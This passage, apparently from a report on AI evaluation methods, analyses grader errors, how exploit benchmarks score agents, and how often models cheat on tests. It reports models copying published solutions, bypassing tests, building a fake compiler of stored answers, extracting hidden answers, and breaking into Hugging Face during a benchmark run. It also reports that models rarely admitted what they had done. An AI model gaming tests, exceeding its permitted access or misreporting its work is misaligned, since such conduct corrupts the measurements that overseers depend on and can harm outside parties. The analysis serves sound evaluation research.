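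Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the original HumanEval tests accept. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a replication of the 2024 result from Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured something different, the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs. Then about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are rarer but harder to catch, so testers need to measure the grader's error rate for each new model.

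More checking doesn't always help either. Iyengar used verdicts from eight models on answers to two sets of questions. On MATH-500, a single judge accepted 51% of wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised this to 53%, and raised the acceptance of right answers from 93% to 96%. The acceptance rate rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so the share of accepted answers that were right fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and adding judges who make the same mistake doesn't correct it. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine verdicts instead of one added 4.8 points when the model made 64 tries.

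Tests that a model writes for itself can have the same problem. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming problems where the selector began from a false premise. On HumanEval+, increasing the number of tests the selector wrote from 5 to 30 barely changed how often it chose a wrong program when a right one was available, because the new tests came from the same misunderstanding as the old ones.

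Checkers can improve, though. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a checking model selects answers better on long agent tasks when it uses a finer scoring scale, repeats its evaluation and judges each criterion separately. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the gain on any question depends on the checker's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers it accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts.

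A checker that rejects correct answers can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. In Iyengar's data on software agents, filtering a single attempt through a model-based checker cut the rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no other attempt to use when the checker rejected a correct one.

### When the user has the same check

Much of this matters less when real users can run the same check as the benchmark, because finding the right answer among many attempts is then a fair part of the job. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where such checks already exist, as they do for executable code and formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

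Stroebl and colleagues also treat proof checkers as an exception to their ceiling, since a proof that passes is correct. But a checker can only confirm the statement it is given. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open models to add formal specifications to C programs so that a prover could verify a given claim about each one. Some models changed the program or the claim. Excluding these cases lowered scores by about a fifth on average. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of newer programs verified within 32 tries fell from 23% to 3%. Checking that the program and the claim are unchanged would catch these cases, whether or not the model intended to fool the prover.

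Using DeepSeek-V3.2, Xu and colleagues compared five independent attempts with five rounds in which the agent could use feedback from a prover. The agent verified 25.8% of the newer programs with independent attempts and 57.5% with feedback. Users could provide the same feedback in real work, so this gain counts as usable ability, unlike most of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

Software is harder to check than proofs but easier than answers to expert questions. A programmer can run the code and usually has some tests, but not the hidden tests that decide the benchmark score. The SWE-bench Verified result suggests that much of the gain from retries can remain without access to those hidden tests, while the HumanEval results show that weak tests can make gains appear where there are none.

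To find out how much of a rise is usable, a tester can redo the scoring with only the checks a user would have. The agent or selector has to commit to one answer at each budget, and a separate, stricter grader marks it. What this means in practice depends on the benchmark:

| Kind of benchmark | Check a user would have | Result to count at each budget |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | The proof checker | Any accepted proof of the original, unchanged statement |
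| Programming problems with example tests | The example tests | The program chosen with those tests, marked on a larger hidden set |
| Repairs to existing software | Running the code and its existing tests | One chosen repair, marked on hidden tests |
| Tasks on a live system | The system's response | Any success within the number of tries the real system would allow |
| Expert questions | Usually none, except a paid expert | The final answer, a majority vote or a selector's choice |
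| Medical or other open-ended advice | Usually none | One final answer, with several independent gradings |

If a paid expert checks the answers, the expert's fee should be counted with the token cost on the horizontal axis. If a realistic selector is too expensive to build, a tester can publish both the score for one final answer and pass@k. A user's results should normally fall between the two. A large gap means that much of the pass@k score depends on picking a correct answer from the k attempts, which the user may be unable to do.

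## How exploit benchmarks score an agent

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. Most exploit benchmarks give agents old versions of software with known flaws that developers have since fixed, and measure how far the agents get towards a working attack. Grading is easier than on expert questions because an attack on a test system either works or fails, and a real attacker could check whether it works in much the same way. The score still depends on what earns credit, how many runs count and when the tester stops the agent.

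### Sixteen steps and 300 turns

Many security benchmarks count a task as solved once the agent makes the program crash. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) argue that this leaves out the hard part, because turning a crash into control of the program takes different skills. Their benchmark covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and Edge, with its normal defences switched on. The agent gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix for it. It can earn credit for 16 steps in five tiers. The last three columns below show on how many of the 41 flaws a model reached each tier in at least one of three runs.

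| Tier | Steps | What the agent has to show | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | It has run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | The flaw has a visible effect, such as a crash | 37 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | Limited control inside the engine's protective barrier | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Access beyond that barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Control of the program, and finally running code of the agent's choice | 18 | 1 | 0 |

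Mythos Preview completed the final step, running code of its choice, on 18 flaws. GPT-5.5 completed it on none using Lee and Brumley's harness, and on one when they replaced that harness with OpenAI's Codex.

An agent can submit any number of times and learns after each submission which steps it has demonstrated. This is oracle feedback, though an attacker with a copy of the program could learn much of it independently. The agent keeps credit for a step even if later submissions fail to repeat it. The grader tests each submission on clean copies of the program, in three rounds with different random values, and gives credit only if all three rounds succeed, so an attack that works only some of the time may score nothing. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that used a fixed value where the correct one changes every round, and none earned credit.

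A run ends after 300 turns, or earlier if the agent takes the final step or stops by itself. Lee and Brumley chose turns because a limit in dollars would penalise expensive models and a limit in hours would penalise slow providers. Their data support the second reason. Models took an average of 32 to 144 turns to first run the faulty code, but the average clock time ranged from under 3 minutes to nearly 4 hours. Some models also write about three times as much per turn as others. The average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $0.81 with Haiku 4.5.

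Lee and Brumley conclude that the turn limit doesn't explain why the publicly available models stalled, because those models' runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. This is fair evidence that the models didn't simply run out of turns, but an agent that stopped early might have succeeded if it had continued. In a second version of the test, the harness prompts an agent to continue if it stops early, to submit its work if it hasn't done so for 50 turns, and to wrap up once it has used three-quarters of its turns. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 instead of 16, and about three times as many of its runs ended in technical failures. Lee and Brumley report the two versions separately so that the main score doesn't mix a model's ability with how well it follows these prompts.

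The 300-turn limit probably did matter for Mythos Preview. When it got past the barrier, it first did so after an average of 206 turns (standard deviation 67), so some of these successes must have come late in the run, and the limit may have prevented others. With the extra prompts, Mythos Preview got past the barrier on 27 flaws instead of 21, but took the final step on 16 instead of 18. In the joint study by AISI and Irregular, newer models were still improving on Irregular's private tasks at budgets of up to 1,000 turns.

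### One set of runs, several scores

A published ExploitBench percentage can be either a mean or a pooled score. The mean, which Epoch AI charts from the public leaderboard, is the average share of the 16 steps that an agent shows in a run. The pooled score, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses, is the share of the 16 steps that an agent shows in at least one of five runs, averaged over the 41 flaws.

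Suppose an agent makes five runs on one flaw and never gets beyond tier 3. The grader marks each step separately, so a run can get credit for a higher step without getting credit for every lower one.

| Run | Tier 5 steps | Tier 4 steps | Tier 3 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| All runs pooled | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

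The mean is 4 steps out of 16, or 25%. The pooled score is 9 out of 16, or 56%, although no run showed more than 6 steps.

Like pass@k, the pooled score rises with the number of runs. A step that an agent shows in a fifth of its runs adds an expected 0.2 to the mean however many runs there are, but its chance of counting in the pooled score is 49% with three runs and 67% with five.

The difference is large in practice. The blog post *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that, on the 18 May 2026 leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 steps (60%) without the extra prompts and 9.90 (62%) with them. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists Mythos Preview at 74.2%. Pooling probably explains most of the extra 12 to 15 points.

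The same announcement gives 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. On OpenAI's figures, Sol is slightly behind Mythos Preview, by about 5 of the 656 possible steps, but comparing Sol's score with Mythos Preview's leaderboard mean would make Sol seem far ahead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) also reports that Sol used only about a third as many output tokens as Mythos Preview, a difference in efficiency that the scores don't reflect.

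Pooling affects the number of complete attacks too. Mythos Preview completed attacks on 18 flaws in the three runs without extra prompts and on 16 in the three runs with them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of these tests, combines all six runs and reports 21. Pooling makes sense for complete attacks, because an attacker who can try six times may need only one success. It makes less sense for partial steps, because one run can't build on what another achieved.

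Neither percentage is the share of flaws that a model exploited. An agent that gets no further than running the faulty code still scores 12.5%, and running that code mostly takes reading the repair. A complete attack can also score below 100%, because the run ends when the agent reaches the final step, even if it hasn't separately demonstrated every lower step.

### A flag and a judge

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives credit only for complete attacks. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw, but by default it doesn't see the fix. It has one attempt at each task and two hours of clock time.

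To succeed, the agent has to retrieve a flag, a secret piece of text that it can reach only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A second agent then acts as a judge and checks that the attack used the flaw named in the task. These are the results with the usual defences switched off:

| Model | Flags captured | Counted successes | Share of flags that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
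| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31% more counted successes, so most of that lead comes from the judge's rule.

The flags that didn't count are still evidence of ability. In most of these cases, the agent found a more powerful flaw near the intended one and used it instead, which would suit a real attacker just as well. Wang and colleagues give two main reasons for their stricter rule. Old software often contains easier flaws, some of which the agent may already know about, and defenders often need to know how serious a particular flaw is.

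The judges seem reliable. Wang and colleagues compared two judge models with human experts on 58 attacks. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. Opus 4.6's only mistakes were accepting 2 of the 28 attacks that used an unrelated flaw. Both models judged most results, and people settled the disagreements, but only Opus 4.6 judged Mythos Preview's runs and its own. If it made mistakes at the same rate there, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to change the ranking.

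A model can fail a task for reasons other than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only 7 times, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and spent an average of 14 minutes per task because it often decided early that the flaw was unusable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The instructions also differed slightly. Cheng and colleagues write that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions.

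When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The headline counts therefore come from attacks on software with less protection than usual.

Mythos Preview did much better against V8 in ExploitBench than in ExploitGym. With defences on, it completed attacks on 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench and 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. Differences in the benchmarks' design may explain the gap. ExploitBench shows the agent the fix for each flaw, pools three runs, and takes its flaws from a public collection of V8 exploits. Many of ExploitGym's flaws come from automated testing, and some may be impossible to exploit. Run length is unlikely to be the main reason, because Mythos Preview averaged 289 calls per task in ExploitGym, close to ExploitBench's limit of 300 turns.

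### Longer runs and impossible tasks

GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of the ExploitGym tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within half an hour. Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well after two hours and had not clearly levelled off at six. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two-hour limit understates what Mythos Preview can do.

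According to the published overlaps, the models together solved 190 different tasks in their two-hour runs. Adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. Since Opus 4.6 had stopped improving, Mythos Preview must account for nearly all of the 49 added tasks. Some of these may be due to a second attempt rather than the longer time.

An agent couldn't score 100% even with unlimited time, because some flaws can crash a program but can't give an attacker control of it. The benchmark doesn't have a reference solution for every task, so nobody knows exactly how many are possible. Its creators think 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the defences off, according to an email exchange reported in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post about an OpenAI model that attacked an outside company during an ExploitGym run in July 2026. With defences on, the share would probably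 be lower.

If the estimate is right, a curve that flattens at 65% could mean the agent has solved every solvable task. Impossible tasks also raise average token use, because a persistent agent may exhaust its budget on each one.

### The budget behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.7%

OpenAI's announcement lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.7% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.5 at 15.1%. According to the text, Sol had six hours per task and GPT-5.5 had two, and Sol scored 24.9% when it also had two. Sol's four extra hours therefore account for 8.8 points of the 18.6-point gap, and the other 9.8 remain when both models have two hours.

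OpenAI also ran the tests on an internal service that generates text faster than its public one, so Sol could do more in two hours than it could on the public service. OpenAI then converted the times to the public service's speed, and some of the converted times exceeded two or six hours. The same time limit can therefore allow different token budgets on different services. Lee and Brumley counted turns to avoid this problem.

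The number of tasks also differs. OpenAI used 869 (502 with ordinary programs, 181 with V8 and 186 with the Linux kernel), while the original study used 898. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks in the original study, or 13.4%. Even if all 120 were among OpenAI's 869, the rate would be only 13.8%, so the smaller set alone doesn't explain OpenAI's figure of 15.1%. The faster service may account for some of the remaining difference.

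Sol's 33.7% is therefore not comparable with the original two-hour results. Mythos Preview's 157 successes, or 17.5%, are more comparable to Sol's 24.9%, though the service and the set of tasks still differ. A rough comparison at six hours is also possible. Mythos Preview can't have solved more than the 239 tasks that at least one model solved, which is 26.6% of 898. Sol's 33.7% is about 293 tasks, so Sol was probably the stronger model on this benchmark, even allowing for some help from the faster service.

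If 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable, Sol solved 48% to 56% of the solvable ones. Its score rose with the extra hours, so it had not levelled off at two hours. This matters when OpenAI judges a model against a capability threshold.

### Steps through a network

The Last Ones tests whether an agent can carry out a long series of actions across a network. The agent starts without passwords and must move through about 20 machines in four parts of the network to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Testers can report the share of runs that reach the end or the average number of steps completed out of 32. McFadyen and colleagues instead grouped the steps into nine milestones and gave credit for each one reached.

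Folkerts and colleagues, who introduced the exercise in March 2026, reported gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. This is a relative increase in the average number of steps completed. It can't be a rise in the share of finished runs, because no model had finished the exercise by then. It also can't be 59 percentage points, because that would be about 19 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the second-best model in AISI's April tests after Mythos Preview, averaged only 16 steps in total. A rise from about 10 steps to 16, or 19 percentage points, would fit the figure.

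In AISI's chart of average steps, the number of runs behind three of the curves (Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Opus 4.5) drops from 15 to 5 once the budget passes 10 million tokens. This change can make a curve jump even if no agent has completed another step. For example, if the 15 runs have completed an average of 8 steps at 10 million tokens, but the 5 that continue have completed an average of 10, the curve jumps by 25%. The curves for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 don't have this problem because they use 10 runs throughout.

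Runs can also vary widely around the average number of steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs and finished the exercise in three of them. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16.

Later models finished more often. In AISI's next tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 7 of 10 in AISI's testing, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few runs, these results are imprecise. If Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. AISI's own reports also differ on GPT-5.5's result, giving both 2 and 3 out of 10.

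AISI's capture-the-flag tasks are shorter, and the agent passes only if it submits the hidden text. On the expert-level tasks, Sol scored 95.0% (±9.8 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% (±11.6 points). The two ranges overlap, and Sol's extends past 100%, so these tasks can't measure much further progress. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the token budget for either score, although AISI had found that agents solved some tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens.

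Models had solved most of the tasks in an earlier version of OpenAI's own capture-the-flag suite, so OpenAI replaced that version with 63 public challenges that GPT-5.3 Codex rarely solved even with a lot of compute. GPT-5.5 scored 88.1% on the new set and Sol scored 96.7%. Choosing tasks this way guarantees GPT-5.3 Codex a low score, so the set can't fairly measure how much newer models have improved on it.

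### A total in dollars

SCONE-bench scores an agent by how much money it can take from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds. The agent has to find a flaw in each contract and exploit it in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after 1 January 2026, the latest date covered by any tested model's training data. They gave each model eight tries per contract, converted its best result into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack, and added up the 12 amounts.

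Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of its lead to its being the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. No other model exploited the makina contract, and only Opus 4.7 also exploited the truebit contract.

In a total like this, one contract can outweigh all the others. Suppose 11 contracts hold $1 million each and the twelfth holds $24 million. A model that empties the first 11 scores $11 million, less than half the score of a model that empties only the twelfth. Counting the best of eight tries also adds luck, so two equally able models could end up $24 million apart.

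A dollar total gives more credit to an attack that takes more money from the same contract, which a pass-or-fail score would miss. But the total also depends on how much money the contracts held. Cheng and colleagues report that it has doubled every 0.7 months across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. They estimated the trend's uncertainty by resampling the models' totals, which doesn't show how much the trend might change with a different set of 12 contracts. They also don't state a token or time limit for each try, so readers can't tell how much of the growth came from larger budgets.

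### What the designs protect against

Each of these scoring rules addresses one way a score could mislead but leaves other problems unsolved. ExploitBench's random values prevent an agent from scoring with a copied answer, but Lee and Brumley think the agents did draw on general methods learned in training, much as human experts do. ExploitBench also doesn't test whether an attack would work on an unknown version of the software. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues blocked most internet access so that an agent couldn't look up a published attack. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and AISI notes that the test's network is smaller and simpler than a real company's.

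| Benchmark | What the design guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Treating a crash as a complete attack; copied answers; differences in provider speed | Whether more than 300 turns would help; whether the attack works on other versions |
| ExploitGym | Credit for an easier flaw than the intended one; false reports of success | How far failed attempts got; how many tasks are possible; how many tokens fit into the time limit |
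| The Last Ones | Mistaking separate skills for the ability to combine them | Performance against active defenders; the true success rate, with only ten runs |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | False reports of success | Differences between top models near 100%; performance on larger systems |
| SCONE-bench | Recall of known attacks; treating small and large thefts alike | How often a single try succeeds; how much one contract affects the total |

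## When the model cheats on the test

The random values and judges in exploit benchmarks block some shortcuts, but designers can't foresee them all. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints.

By this definition, a model does not cheat when it finds a clever solution that the rules permit, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it used a loophole in an airline's policy. Nor does it cheat when it attempts the intended task and passes by luck or because a faulty grader accepts a wrong answer. Answers memorized in training make a score as misleading as cheating does, but using them breaks no rule.

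### Where the line falls

Cybench's challenges come from past hacking competitions, and people have published solutions to many of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access when it ran the benchmark. CAISI later found that GPT-5 had looked up a published solution, copied the flag and submitted it. CAISI's instructions hadn't prohibited this, and the model hadn't exploited a bug. So whether it cheated under METR's definition depends on what constraints it should have expected.

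CAISI counts this as cheating. CAISI's *Background* explains that a solution undermines a measurement if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or intended. This rule makes sense for interpreting scores, because a new real-world target has no published solution. But CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* accepts some internet use, such as looking up software documentation, which human experts also do.

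CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can use a named flaw to produce a certain effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Several models took the server down by a cruder method unrelated to the flaw. CAISI's instructions did not originally require the agent to use the named flaw, so they could reasonably be read as allowing any method. CAISI has since added the requirement, so the same action would now clearly be cheating.

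Guessing is harder to classify. All 14 models CAISI checked tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. CAISI lists guessing among its examples of failed cheating, but METR's definition would probably cover it only if the task prohibited guessing. Either way, a correct guess would not be evidence of hacking ability, because the model would have skipped the work the challenge tests.

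### Three time horizons for one model

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon at 50% success in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
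| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest figure is about a day and a half of skilled human work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks at 40 hours a week. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. When METR drops the cheating runs, the confidence interval extends to nearly six years of full-time work, because several of the long tasks have no data left.

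To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the chance of success falls to 50%. A strong model solves most of the short tasks, so the crossing point depends mainly on the longest ones, and there are few of those. Suppose a model attempts 70 tasks once each:

| Task length | Tasks | Solved honestly | Passed by cheating | Failed |
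|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 64 hours | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, depends on how six cheating runs out of 70 are counted. If they count as failures, the success rate is 80% on the 4-hour tasks and 33% on the 16-hour tasks, and the horizon is about 10 hours. If they are dropped, the horizon rises to about 23 hours, but only four long runs remain to support that estimate. If they count as successes, the model passes 75% of the 64-hour tasks, so its horizon is longer than any task in the test.

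Each way of scoring a cheating run relies on an assumption that may be wrong. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Dropping the run assumes that the remaining tasks are as hard for the model as the full set, but they are easier if models cheat most on tasks they can't solve.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because Sol cheated on the independent test meant to inform this judgement, METR had to depend partly on the developer's own results.

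### How often models cheat

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the share of CAISI's past test runs that had succeeded through cheating. CAISI had used AI models to search the transcripts and people to confirm each case. The search may have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds:

| Benchmark | How the models cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up flags or solutions online | 0.3% |
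| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Got past the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Produced the effect without using the named flaw | 4.8% |

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. The relatively high rate on CVE-Bench partly reflects faults in the benchmark, since several models found loopholes in the same few of its 15 tasks.

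A later audit found far more cheating on Cybench. *The Setup Shapes the Score*, a blog post by LayerLens, which sells evaluation tools, reports that the security company Dreadnode examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 of the challenges. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes relied on shortcuts such as published solutions. Excluding those passes, the pass rate was 26.1%. About 15% of all runs passed by using shortcuts, roughly 50 times CAISI's rate. The two audits may have differed in their models, internet access and definitions, so neither rate reliably shows how much cheating affects other Cybench scores.

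*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked tried to cheat, successfully or not, in some cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews the transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. This is some reassurance about its cybersecurity scaling curves, although reviewers could miss cheating that leaves no obvious trace. Asking the models doesn't solve this problem, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

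### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. They altered the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore counted as cheating, so they did not have to separate cheating from honest work, as audits of ordinary tests do.

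GPT-5 cheated on 76% of software repair tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming problems from LiveCodeBench when one expected answer was wrong. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, its cheating rate fell from 92% under loosely worded instructions to 1% under the strictest ones.

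These figures come from tasks where honest work can't succeed, so they don't measure how much of an ordinary score comes from cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is closer to ordinary conditions because its machine-learning tasks contain optional shortcuts. Judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs produced no experiments. In the rest, it cheated 46.8% of the time. Telling agents to keep their results valid lowered the overall rate by only about 6 points, so the large effect that strict instructions had on GPT-5 doesn't occur in every test.

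### Does cheating grow with the budget?

A longer run gives an agent more time to find a flaw in the test. Suppose an agent can't solve a task honestly but has a 1% chance of finding a way to cheat in each million tokens. Its chance of passing is 1% with a budget of 1 million tokens and about 39% with 50 million. An agent that can solve the task honestly will often finish long before then. Late successes are therefore more suspect, especially on a benchmark like ExploitGym, where perhaps a third of the tasks are impossible.

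AISI saw an extreme example when it accidentally set up a cybersecurity task that no model could solve. The model it was testing tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered a security alert.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer. Most models used the shortcuts more often as the games got harder. In one experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

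Zhong and colleagues found that difficulty had the opposite effect. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. The type of shortcut may explain the difference. Reading a hidden file takes the same effort however hard the game is, but an agent may need to understand a large program before it can get around the program's tests.

In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed also raised their average cheating rate on the repairs with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Their pass rate on the original repairs rose from 80% to 83%. Letting agents stop and ask for human help had a much larger effect, cutting GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%. A harness that keeps an agent working on a task the agent has judged impossible may therefore encourage cheating.

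The effect of longer reasoning is weaker. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, including a sales job where the model could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. All six models in the comparison cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also cheated less with more reasoning in at least one setting. For some models, high effort meant only 16,000 reasoning tokens, so the experiment can't show what happens over millions.

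*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper rise in an experiment from the team's earlier work. Agents had 100 steps to speed up small programs used in AI training. More of the programs ran faster in isolation than sped up real training, and the gap between the two shares grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The gap doesn't measure cheating alone, because an honest improvement can also fail to help in real training. In the paper's main study, which used larger software projects, deliberate exploits were rare.

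One of those exploits shows how an agent with a larger budget can replace honest work with cheating. The agent first wrote a genuine compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. This compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, the agent produced a fake compiler that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The program managing the run chose the fake because it had the highest score on the visible tests.

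*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) examined cheating in much longer runs. Its 1,300 runs on 20 large software projects averaged 27 million input and output tokens. Agents took at least one step towards cheating in 13.8% of the runs and submitted a cheating solution in 10.2%. The benchmark's checks caught all 132 of these submissions, so none of the detected cheating raised a score. Testers who prepare for cheating can therefore limit its effect on scores, even in runs that last many hours.

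Desai and colleagues' results also show why the number of tokens a run uses is a poor guide to the effect of its budget. GPT-5.5 used a median of 400,000 tokens per run in the Terminus 2 harness and 4.8 million in Codex. Yet in a subset of failed runs that they analysed, cheating accounted for 57% of its failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex. The harnesses differ in other ways, but an agent that takes a shortcut may finish sooner, so cheating could raise scores at small budgets too.

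None of these experiments measures how often the same agent cheats successfully on the same tasks at budgets from 1 million to 50 million tokens. A tester could find out by plotting score against budget twice from one set of runs, counting cheating as success in one curve and as failure in the other. If the gap between the curves widened as the budget grew, cheating would explain part of the rise.

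Undetected cheating could make that gap look too small. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the more complex software repairs. If monitors also miss more in longer runs, more of the cheating at large budgets will count as honest success.

### The skill that cheating shows

Cheating can take skill. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, to obtain the benchmark's answers, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. The break-in is strong evidence that the models can attack real computer systems, which is close to what ExploitGym measures, but it doesn't show that they could have exploited the particular flaws the benchmark tests them on.

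In most other cases, the skill used to cheat is further from the one being tested. Copying a published solution shows an ability to search the internet, and disabling a failing check takes hardly any skill. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a hidden answer, it showed that it could find information its testers had tried to conceal, but not that it could do the software work they had set. An evaluator concerned about dangerous abilities should record that ability separately and give no credit for the original task.

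The rate of cheating is a poor measure of skill because it also depends on whether a model is inclined to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The versions with this training cheated 32% to 170% more often, partly because some of those without it couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear relationship with capability, and *EvilGenie* (2025), a test based on programming problems, found no significant overall trend over time.

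## How token limits move results across a threshold

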